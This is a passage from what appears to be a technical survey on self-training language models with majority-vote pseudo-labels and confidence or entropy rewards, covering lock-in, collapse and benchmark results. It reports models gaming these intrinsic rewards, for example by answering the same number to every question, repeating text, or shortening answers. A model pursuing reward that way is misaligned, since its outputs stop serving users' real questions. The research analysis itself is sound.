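Riedler and colleagues tested three models with about 8 billion parameters. Steering alone had little effect on clarification, which stayed below 20 percent on ambiguous questions. Adding a prompt that asked for the desired behaviour worked much better, but without the classifier the models also treated clear questions as ambiguous. The table gives percentages averaged over the three models and two datasets. A response is appropriate if it acknowledges real ambiguity or answers a clear question directly.

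| Method | Acknowledged ambiguity, ambiguous questions | Acknowledged ambiguity, clear questions | Appropriate responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and steering | 86.4 | 66.3 | 59.0 |
| AmbiSteer | 73.6 | 17.0 | 77.0 |

Prompting without steering, the better baseline, gave 61.6 percent appropriate responses, about 15 points fewer than AmbiSteer. If AmbiSteer had correctly classified every question as ambiguous or not, it would have reached 87.7 percent.

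A model can acknowledge an ambiguity and still answer incorrectly. Human raters checked each model's responses to 50 ambiguous questions from the dataset. For each model, 26 to 31 responses contained several answers that all fitted the picture, but another 9 to 16 contained several answers and factual errors.

The classifier's mistakes are more serious for lock-in. When it labels an ambiguous question as clear, AmbiSteer subtracts the vector and pushes the model toward a single interpretation, which may be wrong. On the clarification dataset, the classifier was wrong for 72 to 96 percent of the inappropriate responses, excluding repetitive text.

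## Self-training on majority votes

Self-training changes a model's weights, unlike contrast and steering, which a developer can therefore switch off at any time. In the form covered here, the model answers each question many times, and training then makes its most common answer more likely. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, introduced a version in which the model trains on a test's questions without the correct answers and is then scored on the same questions.

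Each round of training has four steps:

1. *Sample.* The model writes several rollouts for each question, usually between 8 and 64.
2. *Vote.* A program extracts the final answer from each rollout. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, even if it appears in fewer than half of the rollouts.
3. *Reward.* A rollout earns 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. *Update.* A reinforcement learning algorithm makes rollouts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

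The next round starts from the updated model, so the pseudo-labels can change as training goes on.

Suppose five of eight rollouts move the meeting to Friday and three move it to Monday. The average reward is 5/8, so the update makes each Friday rollout more likely, with weight 3/8, and each Monday rollout less likely, with weight 5/8. If all eight choose Friday, every reward equals the average and the question no longer changes the model. As *CoRE* (2026) notes, the vote is the only supervision the model receives, so the rule for finding a consensus determines what the model can learn.

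### Early gains

*TTRL* reports that trained models can do better than the original model's majority vote, even though training only rewards agreement with the vote. It also reports that they come close to models trained on the same questions with the correct answers.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report that the majority vote over 1,024 answers from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8 percent. After training, the model's single answers averaged 68.1 percent. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.3 and 48.9 percent. The paper labels the test AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, but the scores look more like results on AMC, an easier competition. In a later replication, an instruction-tuned version of the smaller model scored 19.1 percent on AIME 2024 and 53.7 percent on AMC.

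A model can become more accurate than its first majority votes because it uses the same weights to answer every question. Training on one question can improve its answers to another, so a later vote on that other question may be correct even if the first was wrong.

Many rewards can be correct even when the vote is wrong. Suppose one wrong answer appears in three of eight rollouts, the right answer in one, and four other wrong answers in one each. The first answer wins the vote, but the other four wrong answers still correctly receive zero reward, so half of the rewards are correct. He and colleagues call the share of correct rewards *reward accuracy* and the share of correct votes *label accuracy*. As the rollouts converge on a wrong answer, reward accuracy falls, and it reaches zero when all of them give that answer.

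In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) developed nearly the same method at about the same time. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems, with 32 rollouts per problem, and tested it on problems from other competitions. After training on 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, or on 919 from past AIME contests, the model did about as well as a copy trained with the correct answers. At its best, it solved about twice as many test problems as the original model.

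They also trained the model on the test questions themselves. Voting with the trained model was only somewhat more accurate than voting with the original. This suggests that much of the benefit of such training comes from making a single answer as good as a vote, which is useful because a single answer takes far less compute to produce.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported the replication in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They trained five instruction-tuned models on six tests and recorded accuracy at the end of training, so the scores reflect any late decline. The table shows percent accuracy before and after training, with the number of questions in brackets. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and the last column is the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test.

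| Model | AIME 2024 (30) | AIME 2025 (30) | AMC (83) | MATH-500 (500) | GPQA (198) | MMLU-Pro (1,351) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.9 → 3.3 | 0.8 → collapse | 22.0 → 33.6 | 50.7 → 62.3 | 24.1 → 23.5 | 39.5 → 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.9 → 16.7 | 2.4 → 3.3 | 34.3 → 44.8 | 63.5 → 70.9 | 29.6 → 28.8 | 53.6 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.2 → 20.0 | 6.1 → 17.4 | 43.1 → 52.7 | 74.0 → 79.5 | 34.3 → 36.9 | 72.4 → 76.1 |
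| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.1 → 19.1 | 8.0 → 15.2 | 46.8 → 53.7 | 73.2 → 77.9 | 25.8 → 28.4 | 55.2 → 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.4 → 13.3 | 0.3 → collapse | 18.5 → 29.9 | 40.3 → 57.4 | 26.4 → 27.9 | 43.5 → collapse |

Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 cases, fell in four and collapsed in three. Every model improved on AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500. The two models whose accuracy collapsed on AIME 2025 could solve almost none of its problems to begin with, so nearly all their votes were wrong.

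### Collapse onto a single answer

Training failed more severely when Shafayat and colleagues used DAPO, a collection of about 17,000 difficult competition problems. Test accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did with correct answers. After roughly 400 to 600 updates, it peaked at about three quarters of the final accuracy of a model trained with correct answers, then fell sharply.

The fall coincided with a sudden jump in the voting reward. By then the model was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer, nearly regardless of the question. This earns the maximum reward because a model that answers 7 to everything has rollouts that agree on every question, and the reward doesn't depend on whether different questions get different answers. Training on MATH led to a similar decline after more than two passes through the problems. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that collapse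 comes sooner on harder problems because learning to solve them is much harder than agreeing on an answer.

### How a small lead grows

He and colleagues worked out how far one vote can move a model. Let p be the probability that a rollout ends in the majority answer. Suppose that training continues until it reaches the best compromise between the reward and a penalty of strength β for drifting from the model that produced the votes. The new probability is then

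p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Such a full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), whether that answer is right or wrong. The probabilities of all the other answers shrink by the same factor. The table shows what happens with β = 1 when a wrong answer starts out slightly more likely than the right one.

| Full updates | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other answers |
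|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

The three updates raise the odds of the wrong answer over the right one from 1.1:1 to 23:1, so a later hint would have to be about 20 times as strong as one given beforehand to switch the model to the right answer. If the right answer had started with 40 percent, the same updates would have raised accuracy to 93 percent.

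The convergence theorem of He and colleagues describes what happens if the rounds continue. It has two assumptions:

- *Majority stability*: the same answer wins the vote in every round.
- *Effective learning*: every update makes that answer more probable.

Under these conditions p approaches 1, and the model ends up always giving the answer that won the first vote. It keeps its different ways of reaching that answer, in their original proportions.

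A probability can keep rising and still level off below 1, so the proof uses a stronger version of the second assumption, that each update covers at least a fixed fraction η of the distance to the full update. When p is close to 1, each round then multiplies the combined probability of all other answers by at most roughly 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)). For full updates, η is 1 and the factor is e^(−1/β), or about 0.37 when β = 1.

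The penalty in this argument is always relative to the latest model. If it were relative to the original model throughout, as it often is in reinforcement learning, the wrong answer in the table would stop at 64 percent. In practice this would offer little protection, because engineers use much smaller values of β. At β = 0.005, which He and colleagues tried, the formula multiplies the odds by e^200, and in their experiment the penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 updates. Their default runs have no penalty, so the formula predicts the direction of training better than its speed.

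To check the assumptions, they trained a model separately on each of four problems, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The initial majority answers won every vote. They started with 7 to 15 percent of the rollouts, gained share at each of the first ten updates and reached 98.5 to 99.8 percent after 50.

Training normally uses far fewer rollouts, so the winning answer can change from one round to the next. In the example above, suppose that the remaining 25 percent is scattered over many answers. With eight rollouts, the wrong answer gets more votes than the right one 49 percent of the time, the right answer gets more 36 percent of the time, and they tie otherwise. With 1,024 rollouts, the right answer gets more votes only about 3 percent of the time. So with few rollouts and a small lead, which answer training locks in depends partly on chance.

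Wang and colleagues' results show signs of the predicted end state. Several of the final AIME scores, including 3.3, 13.3, 16.7 and 20.0 percent, match whole numbers of problems out of 30, even though each score averages 32 rollouts per problem. This would happen if all the rollouts for each problem gave the same answer.

The theorem explains lock-in on individual questions, but not the collapse onto one answer for all of them. If the first vote on each question won forever, the final accuracy on those questions would equal the accuracy of the first votes, which is usually higher than that of a single rollout. A model that ends up answering 7 to everything must have changed many of its votes, including correct ones, so majority stability has failed. The theorem treats each question separately, but in a real model an update for one question also affects the others. He et al. attribute collapse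 to amplified errors, but their proof covers only the amplification.

### Two reasons for a wrong vote

Wang and colleagues separate two sources of error in the votes. *Population-majority bias* is systematic error that more rollouts can't correct. *Finite-rollout variation* occurs when the winning answer in a sample differs from the one unlimited sampling would produce, and it becomes rarer with more rollouts.

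Their mathematics covers questions with two possible answers. Let V be the chance that a vote over m rollouts differs from the unlimited vote. If the model's most common answer is right, the vote is wrong with probability V. If that answer is wrong, the vote is wrong with probability 1 − V, because only an unrepresentative sample can elect the right answer. When each rollout is right with probability ρ, they show that

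V ≤ exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²),

so V shrinks exponentially as m grows. The table gives the exact chance of a wrong vote for two values of ρ.

| Rollouts | Each rollout right 60% of the time | Each rollout right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

More rollouts make the majority votes in the middle column more accurate and those in the last column less accurate. If a model is right 40 percent of the time, its majority vote rewards the right answer about a third of the time with 5 rollouts and almost never with 101.

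When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win the vote with less than half of the rollouts, as in the Llama data that Bay and Yearick analysed.

The votes alone generally can't reveal population-majority bias. A 60–40 split between two answers looks the same whichever is right, and more rollouts only measure the split more precisely. The remedy Wang and colleagues propose therefore deals only with finite-rollout variation.

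*TRUER* (2026) examines the errors that remain after this kind of training. On questions where the vote missed the correct answer, models often still produced it at least once in 32 rollouts, and the gap was especially large for a small Qwen3 model on AMC problems. Most of the remaining reward errors were false positives, meaning rewards for wrong answers, which is what lock-in would produce. After three updates in the earlier example, 93 percent of rollouts are rewarded for a wrong answer, and the 4 percent that are correct go unrewarded.

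### Rise and fall on 17,000 problems

He and colleagues studied the collapse in detail with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a 1.7-billion-parameter model not yet trained to follow instructions. They trained it on DAPO-17k, the same large collection that Shafayat and colleagues used, with 8 rollouts per problem. They trained a second copy on the correct answers. They then tested each copy by having it write 32 solutions to every problem from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023.

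At first, the copy trained on votes matched or beat the other copy. The voting reward then kept rising while reward accuracy and test scores fell. The researchers varied the temperature, the number of rollouts, the size of each update and the drift penalty, and nearly every setting eventually led to decline. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates, roughly four passes through the data. Performance also rose and then fell when rewards were based on the model's confidence instead of votes.

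The model collapsed sooner with more rollouts. It collapsed within 180 updates with 32 rollouts per problem and within 220 with 16, but remained stable for the full pass of about 270 updates with 8 or fewer. He and colleagues explain that a larger sample strengthens the signal in favour of the majority answer. But Wang and colleagues found that increasing the number of rollouts from 16 to 32 and 64 made training on AMC steadier and more successful.

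The two sources of vote error may explain why these results differ. On DAPO-17k, at most about a quarter of the small model's votes were right, so larger samples mostly removed lucky votes for correct answers. Before training on AMC, Wang and colleagues' model got 47 percent of its single answers right, so its votes were probably right more often than not, and larger samples mostly removed unlucky votes for wrong answers. The models and training algorithms also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test.

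How long a model can self-train before it fails also depends on its earlier training. On DAPO-17k, Llama-3.1-8B failed by update 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by update 200. Another 1.5B Qwen model, already trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, kept its reward accuracy above 80 percent throughout the run.

### Small and large training sets

To test how the number of problems affects training, He and colleagues trained on random subsets of DAPO-17k with 32 to 16,384 problems. Each run made 600 updates, using 32 problems per update. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems using three random seeds, training never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

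The model trained on each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest, so repetition alone doesn't cause collapse. He et al. propose that a small set leads to *localized overfitting*, in which the model memorizes answers to particular problems without changing its general behaviour. As evidence, they measured the model's drift from its starting point, which was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. But collapse itself causes drift, so the difference could be a result of the collapse instead of its cause.

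Shafayat and colleagues give a more specific reason. When they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the rollouts for nearly every problem soon agreed on one answer. All rollouts for a problem then received the same reward, so updates had almost no effect and accuracy stayed high. With a large collection, training keeps reaching problems on which the rollouts still disagree, so it continues to reward any general habit that produces agreement, including giving the same answer to every problem.

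Both explanations suggest that training on the questions of a small test should be fairly safe. He and colleagues tried this with the 40 problems of AMC 2023. Accuracy rose and then levelled off, and scores on AIME 2024 improved too.

The accuracy of the votes matters as well as the number of problems. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, all five models gained from about 600 updates on the 500 problems of MATH-500, whereas 512 DAPO problems caused collapse in the same number of updates. MATH-500 is much easier, and four of the five models could already solve at least half of it, so a much larger share of their votes was right. A large set can be safe if the votes are good enough, at least for training of that length.

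Training on a small set can also fail. When Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, almost every vote was wrong. The rollouts came to agree almost completely, and accuracy fell from 0.8 percent to zero. Wang et al. call this collapse, but the convergence theorem also predicts this result when the first votes are wrong. They report results only on the training problems, so the model may or may not have become worse at others. He et al. warn that the conditions they call safe do not guarantee safety in every case. None of the models in these experiments has more than 8 billion parameters, and a larger model would probably vote correctly on more of the DAPO problems.

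### Wrong votes that raised other scores

In their most surprising experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on problems where the majority vote was almost always wrong. To find these problems, they sampled 64 answers from the model to each DAPO problem and looked for cases where a wrong answer won with more than 40 percent of the votes. They then trained the model on 32 of these problems, using fresh votes over 8 rollouts.

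In a few early updates, one or two of the votes matched the correct answer. After about 100 updates none did, and agreement among the rollouts kept growing, so training had locked in the wrong answers. The model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still went up.

The gains were small, at most about 2 points on AIME 2024 and 5 on AMC 2023. Over the 200 updates, scores ranged from roughly 4 to 6 percent on AIME and from 33 to 38 percent on AMC. Random variation in the sampled answers could move an AIME score of this size by up to about 0.7 points in either direction, so the AMC result is more convincing. Even with no gain, it would be notable that training on 32 wrong answers did so little harm.

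Localized overfitting can explain why there was little harm, but not why scores rose, because purely local changes would leave other problems unaffected. He and colleagues explain the gains by proposing that training makes the model more decisive in general, and they support this with runs on single problems. Being more decisive helps on any problem where the model's favoured answer is right, even if its favoured answers to the training problems were all wrong. The two explanations are compatible only if the general change is large enough to raise scores on other problems but too small to cause collapse.

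If self-training helps by making the model more decisive, sampling at a lower temperature from the model as it was before self-training should bring much of the same gain. The tests used a temperature of 0.6, so there is some room to lower it. This comparison would require no training.

Another possibility is that the model learned the format of an answer. A rollout can be rewarded only if the program finds a final answer in it, so the reward favours rollouts that finish within the length limit and put the answer in the expected place. The model can learn this equally well when the majority answer is wrong. In *No Free Lunch* (2025), Zhang et al. similarly attribute the early gains from such rewards to correct formatting, and the later decline to the loss of words that mark a turn in the reasoning. He et al. object that this account can't be used to predict when training will help. They point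 out that base models start with higher entropy, and so should have more of these words to lose, but collapse sooner. Their objection concerns the decline and doesn't undermine the explanation of the early gains.

Format learning is a plausible explanation here because Qwen3-1.7B-Base had no instruction training. It is less likely to explain the gains in the replication by Wang and colleagues, who chose instruction-tuned models partly to avoid such effects. A control would reward every rollout that ends in a readable answer, whatever the answer is. If scores rose as much as they did with majority voting, the votes would have contributed nothing to the gains.

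Contamination could also have contributed. AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 were public before Qwen3 was released, so the model may have seen the problems and their solutions during its original training. Almost any training that makes such a model more decisive could bring out answers it had memorized. He and colleagues acknowledge this concern about Qwen models and included Llama models in their wider comparison partly for this reason, but they ran the wrong-vote experiment only on a Qwen model. Contamination probably doesn't explain all the gains from voting, since Llama-3.2-3B also improved on four of the six tests in the replication. Researchers could test its role in the wrong-vote result by repeating the experiment with a Llama model and scoring it on problems published after the model's training ended.

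Whichever explanation is right, the model now answers the 32 training problems incorrectly almost every time. Scores on other tests can't reveal this damage, but in test-time training it would matter most, because the user wants answers to the training questions themselves.

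## Training a model to be more confident

Voting works only if a program can compare the final answers, which rules out most open-ended writing. Engineers can instead reward the model's confidence. *Entropy minimization* trains a model to make its predictions less spread out. In 2025 it produced large gains in mathematics, in one case after ten updates on a single problem. But the training signal does not measure correctness, and researchers disagree about whether lower entropy causes the gains or only accompanies them.

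### From classifiers to language models

Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio proposed entropy minimization in 2004 for classifiers that learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The method assumes that the examples of each class form a cluster, so the boundary between two classes should run through the sparse gap between their clusters. A classifier is least confident about examples near its boundary, so training it to be more confident about the unlabelled examples pushes the boundary away from them and, ideally, into the gap.

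If a classifier gives class A a probability of p, its log-odds are z = log(p/(1 − p)). Gradient descent on the entropy changes z in proportion to z · p(1 − p), which has the same sign as z, so each example on its own moves further toward the class the classifier already prefers. Correction is possible because all the examples share one set of parameters. If the decision boundary cuts off the edge of a cluster, updates from the many examples on the correct side can move the boundary past the few on the wrong side.

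Entropy minimization pushes a classifier's boundary out of crowded regions, which is a mistake when classes overlap, because the true boundary then runs through a crowded region. Training also goes wrong if most of a cluster starts on the wrong side of the boundary. Tent, a 2020 method that minimizes a trained classifier's entropy on new data unlike its training data, runs this risk. Tent is based on the assumption that a well-adapted model makes confident predictions, but a badly adapted model can also become confident.

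The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives two conditions for this training to help language models: the model must already give good solutions a useful amount of probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the questions at hand. Unlike a classifier, which can't change its inputs, a language model writes the text on which engineers measure its entropy, so it can get a higher reward just by writing more predictable text.

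### Four measures of confidence

In the formulas below, T is the number of tokens in a rollout, y_t is the token at position t, p_t is the model's distribution at that position, H is entropy, and V is the size of the vocabulary.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Token entropy | −(1/T) · Σ_t H(p_t) |
| Sequence log-probability | (1/T) · Σ_t log p_t(y_t) |
| Whole-answer probability | Π_t p_t(y_t) |
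| Self-certainty | −(1/(T·V)) · Σ_t Σ_v log(V · p_t(v)) |

Token entropy is calculated from the probabilities of every token the model could have written, while the next two rewards depend only on the tokens it did write. Self-certainty measures how far each next-token distribution is from one in which all tokens are equally likely.

These rewards can rank the same distributions differently. With a vocabulary of three tokens, the probabilities 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10 have an entropy of 0.92 bits, while 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 have 1.07 bits, so the entropy reward is higher for the first distribution. Self-certainty is higher for the second, at 1.31 bits compared with 0.74. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so almost ruling out one token raises it more than choosing between the other two.

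### Format and reasoning

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced RENT, which rewards a model for low token entropy. The model writes five responses to each question, and GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, makes those with lower average entropy more likely. The researchers tested six instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For every test except GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, they trained the models on the test questions themselves, without the answers.

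Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained each model with a reward for correct format alone, to separate gains in format from gains in reasoning. The table shows their results in percent, averaged over the six models.

| Test | Before training | Format reward | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.3 | 79.0 | 80.7 |
| MATH500 | 58.9 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| AMC | 31.5 | 34.7 | 38.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 12.8 |
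| GPQA | 23.5 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

Over the five tests, RENT raised scores by 5.7 points and the format reward raised them by 2.8, so rewarding format alone could produce about half of the gain. On GPQA the share was two thirds. Before training, five of the six models scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing on that test, probably because the grader couldn't read many of their answers. On AIME, more than half of RENT's advantage over the format reward came from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which rose from 11.0 to 27.0 percent with RENT and to 15.6 percent with the format reward.

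Sharpening could have produced the rest of the gain just by removing sampling errors, without improving reasoning, because the researchers tested at a temperature of 0.8. Comparing the results with greedy decoding of the original models would help to settle this.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including three on confidence rewards, and found that most had understated how well the models performed before training. According to a LessWrong post with the same critique, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, better prompts, answer parsing and temperature settings could reproduce the gains without training, and some trained models did worse than the original models did when tested correctly.

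Prabhudesai and colleagues thank these critics for advice on evaluation, and their table seems to reflect that advice. But they still write that the specialized mathematics models start at or near zero, although the table lists MATH500 scores of 74 and 83 percent for those models before training.

### Ten updates on one problem

In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model without rewards. They sampled text from the model and adjusted its parameters to lower the entropy of its predictions at each position in that text. The method needed only ten updates on a single problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail. The table gives the average score, in percent, over six tests of mathematics, logic and programming.

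| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.2 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.3 | 49.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, already trained with reinforcement learning | 49.3 | 44.5 |

Gao and colleagues did not include a format-only control, but their results suggest that format played a large part in the gains. The biggest gain was in a model without instruction training, while the instruction-tuned model got slightly worse. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 53.0 to 78.8 percent, close to the 77.0 percent that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored without entropy minimization.

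The scores in the table also come from favourable runs, because Gao and colleagues report peak performance. Sixteen runs that differed only in random seed could differ by a factor of two in average score. Gao and colleagues chose a sampling temperature of 0.5 for training partly because its larger variation gave higher peaks.

The method also needed labels to choose a suitable problem, because finding one that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed requires knowing the answer. The dataset gives the answer to the sail problem as 12.8 miles per hour, but the exact value is about 12.7, so checking solutions against it may have counted some correct ones as wrong.

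Performance peaked at around the tenth update and then declined, although entropy kept falling. Gao and colleagues conclude that entropy minimization reshapes a model's distribution and teaches it little. Reinforcement learning with correct answers improved a model after entropy minimization, but entropy minimization after reinforcement learning steadily made it worse.

### Twenty-five problems, one at a time

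Average scores don't show which answers changed, so He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems, with sequence log-probability as the reward. Each run had 100 updates with eight rollouts per update. The greedy answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in its original answer, right or wrong.

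How training changed the model's answers depended on the rollout with the highest reward. On the two corrected problems, this rollout was usually right even when the greedy answer was wrong. On the problem that got worse, it alternated between right and wrong. Where the model became more confident in a wrong answer, the highest-reward rollout was wrong almost throughout training.

The earlier two-token example, in which *ab*, *ba* and *bb* have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, shows how this can happen. Greedy decoding gives *ba*, but *ab* has the highest reward. With a drift penalty of β = 0.5, each full update squares the probabilities and rescales them. After two updates, *ab* has 0.58, *ba* 0.34 and *bb* 0.09, so *a* is the more likely first token and greedy decoding gives *ab*. Training has therefore corrected the greedy answer if *ab* is right, but made it wrong if *ba* is right.

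In this example, *ab* was the most probable complete answer before training, and training made greedy decoding produce it. The same process can explain why flips were rare, since the greedy answer is often already the most probable one. However, He and colleagues tracked the highest-reward rollout during training, when it and the greedy answer were converging. A stricter test would predict the outcome from rollouts sampled before the first update.

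They then trained the model, one problem at a time, on six problems for which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong. After each run, they tested it on two problems it hadn't trained on. The model's greedy answers to both changed from wrong to right, even as it became more confident in its wrong answers to the training problems.

As with majority votes, training on one problem can change the model's answers to others. Lowering the temperature never changes a greedy answer, so the change here must involve something more. The model may have begun to favour complete answers that were already highly probable, as in the two-token example. Format learning may also have contributed, as it may have in the wrong-vote experiment on the same model.

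The choice of test problems favoured correction. Both had changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so the model was already inclined toward the right answers. He and colleagues didn't include the problem that had changed from right to wrong. If sharpening spreads between problems, it should be able to make right answers wrong just as easily on problems the model hasn't trained on.

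### Short answers and repetition

With longer training on DAPO-17k's 17,000 problems, confidence rewards failed in different ways. He et al. compared the four rewards above with majority voting on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tuning each separately.

*Whole-answer probability* led to very short answers, the same bias that Huang and colleagues saw when they selected answers by probability. A careful 100-token solution with an average probability of 0.98 per token earns 0.13, while a ten-token guess with an average of 0.85 earns 0.20. He and colleagues suggest that correcting for length would probably reduce this bias.

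*Token entropy* and *sequence log-probability* led to repetition. Both are averages over tokens, so a model can improve them by adding text that is easy to predict. If a solution of 100 tokens has an average entropy of 0.5 bits and the model adds 300 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 bits each, the average falls to 0.13 bits, although the solution is no better.

*Self-certainty* and *majority voting* declined more slowly and didn't collapse within one pass through the data. Majority voting scores only the final answer, so repeated or missing text doesn't raise the reward by itself. He et al. attribute self-certainty's stability to its comparison with a uniform distribution, which makes it less aggressive than maximizing probability. Another reason, based on its formula, may be that a model can raise the reward by making thousands of unlikely tokens even less likely, without changing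 its preferred token. But self-certainty is also an average over tokens, so the formula doesn't rule out repetition. Self-certainty also produced smaller gains.

A model can also lower the average by leaving out the uncertain parts of its reasoning. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) found both kinds of failure with token entropy on programming tasks. Some runs produced outputs of the maximum length. In others, accuracy peaked at about 15 percent and fell to about 13 as answers shrank to under 1,400 tokens. Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model made long outputs short but did not improve final accuracy.

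Training that rewards a downward trend in entropy also needs a reward for correct answers. When *ETR* (2026) tested this approach without the correctness reward, the reasoning got shorter but accuracy fell sharply, to 65.0 percent on AMC problems.

### Cause or accompaniment

The strongest evidence that falling entropy can itself raise scores comes from training with random rewards. When Prabhudesai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B rewards of 0 or 1 at random, its average over the five tests rose from 50.2 to 52.8 percent, the same increase as with the format reward. With RENT, the average reached 57.7 percent.

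*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes such gains to *clipping*, a limit on how much one round of training can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012, but one at 0.90 can rise almost to 1. The upper limit therefore restricts rare tokens more than common ones, so entropy falls even when the rewards carry no information.

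Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler setting. Given two options that were equally good on average, GRPO drifted toward the one the original policy was more likely to choose, but REINFORCE, an older algorithm, did not.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the link between entropy and improvement. In its experiments with random rewards, changes in entropy did not directly track changes in performance, and models gained much less on harder data, where they started with lower accuracy. The smaller gains on harder data still fit sharpening, which helps only when a model tends to favour the right answer. Clipping could therefore lower entropy in every run but improve the score in only some.

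Models rewarded for correct answers can improve without losing entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an adjustable bonus that kept its entropy near the starting level. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than that of a copy whose entropy had collapsed. The rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 for programming to 0.63 for following instructions, and was weak on most mathematics tests. So models don't need low entropy to improve when they have outside information, though lowering entropy may still be how they improve without it.

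Jin and colleagues also found that training can weaken the signal that confidence rewards depend on. Before training, the model gave correct responses higher probabilities than wrong ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them, and adding an entropy penalty narrowed it further.

In *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026), the entropy gap between right and wrong rollouts reversed at some important tokens. As training with correct answers went on, entropy at these tokens fell for both, but it ended lower for the wrong rollouts. A confidence reward applied at that point would favour the wrong predictions. This may explain why Gao and colleagues found entropy minimization harmful after reinforcement learning.

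Low entropy can also make a mistake harder to undo. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) took wrong solutions by Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and had the models try again from selected passages. Attempts from low-entropy passages still tended to be wrong, while high-entropy passages allowed more alternatives.

*Visual Latents Know More Than They Say* (2026) gives an example of a confidence reward turning correct answers into wrong ones. On some multiple-choice calculations, none of the options matched the exact result. Before the confidence training, a vision-language model hedged and chose the closest option, which was often right. Afterward, it committed to a specific wrong option.

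### Choosing confident steps without training

Choosing a model's most confident text without training the model helps to separate the value of confidence from the effects of training. In *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (2026) had models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters write several versions of each reasoning step and keep the one with the highest self-certainty. This matched or beat greedy decoding on MATH500 and GSM8K, even with two versions per step.

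On 100 MATH500 problems, Legrand and colleagues varied how long a 3-billion-parameter model kept selecting among 16 versions. Accuracy was highest when the model selected only during the first few steps, and selecting at every step lowered accuracy. The model's confidence evidently gives some indication of which early plan is better, but repeated selection also favours steps the model is confident in for the wrong reasons.

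This seems to conflict with RENT, but the two studies measured different things. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that accuracy correlated much more strongly with confidence near the end of a response than near the beginning. By the end, most of the reasoning is complete, so high confidence may reflect a solution that has already worked out. Choosing a different first step can still change the solution. Late confidence can therefore predict correctness better than early confidence, even if early choices have more effect on whether the answer is correct.

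### Raising entropy only for correct answers

Ordinary reinforcement learning sharpens a model even when it uses correct answers. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) identify two reasons in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*. Suppose a model has two correct ways to solve a problem, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.03. In eight rollouts, the common solution appears at least once 94 percent of the time and the rare one 22 percent. First, training can reward only sampled solutions, so it usually reinforces only the common one, which raises the ratio between them above 10:1. Second, when both appear, each gains in proportion to its original probability, so the common one gains ten times as much and the ratio stays the same.

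*Differential smoothing* counters this by changing the reward r for a rollout y, which has probability π(y):

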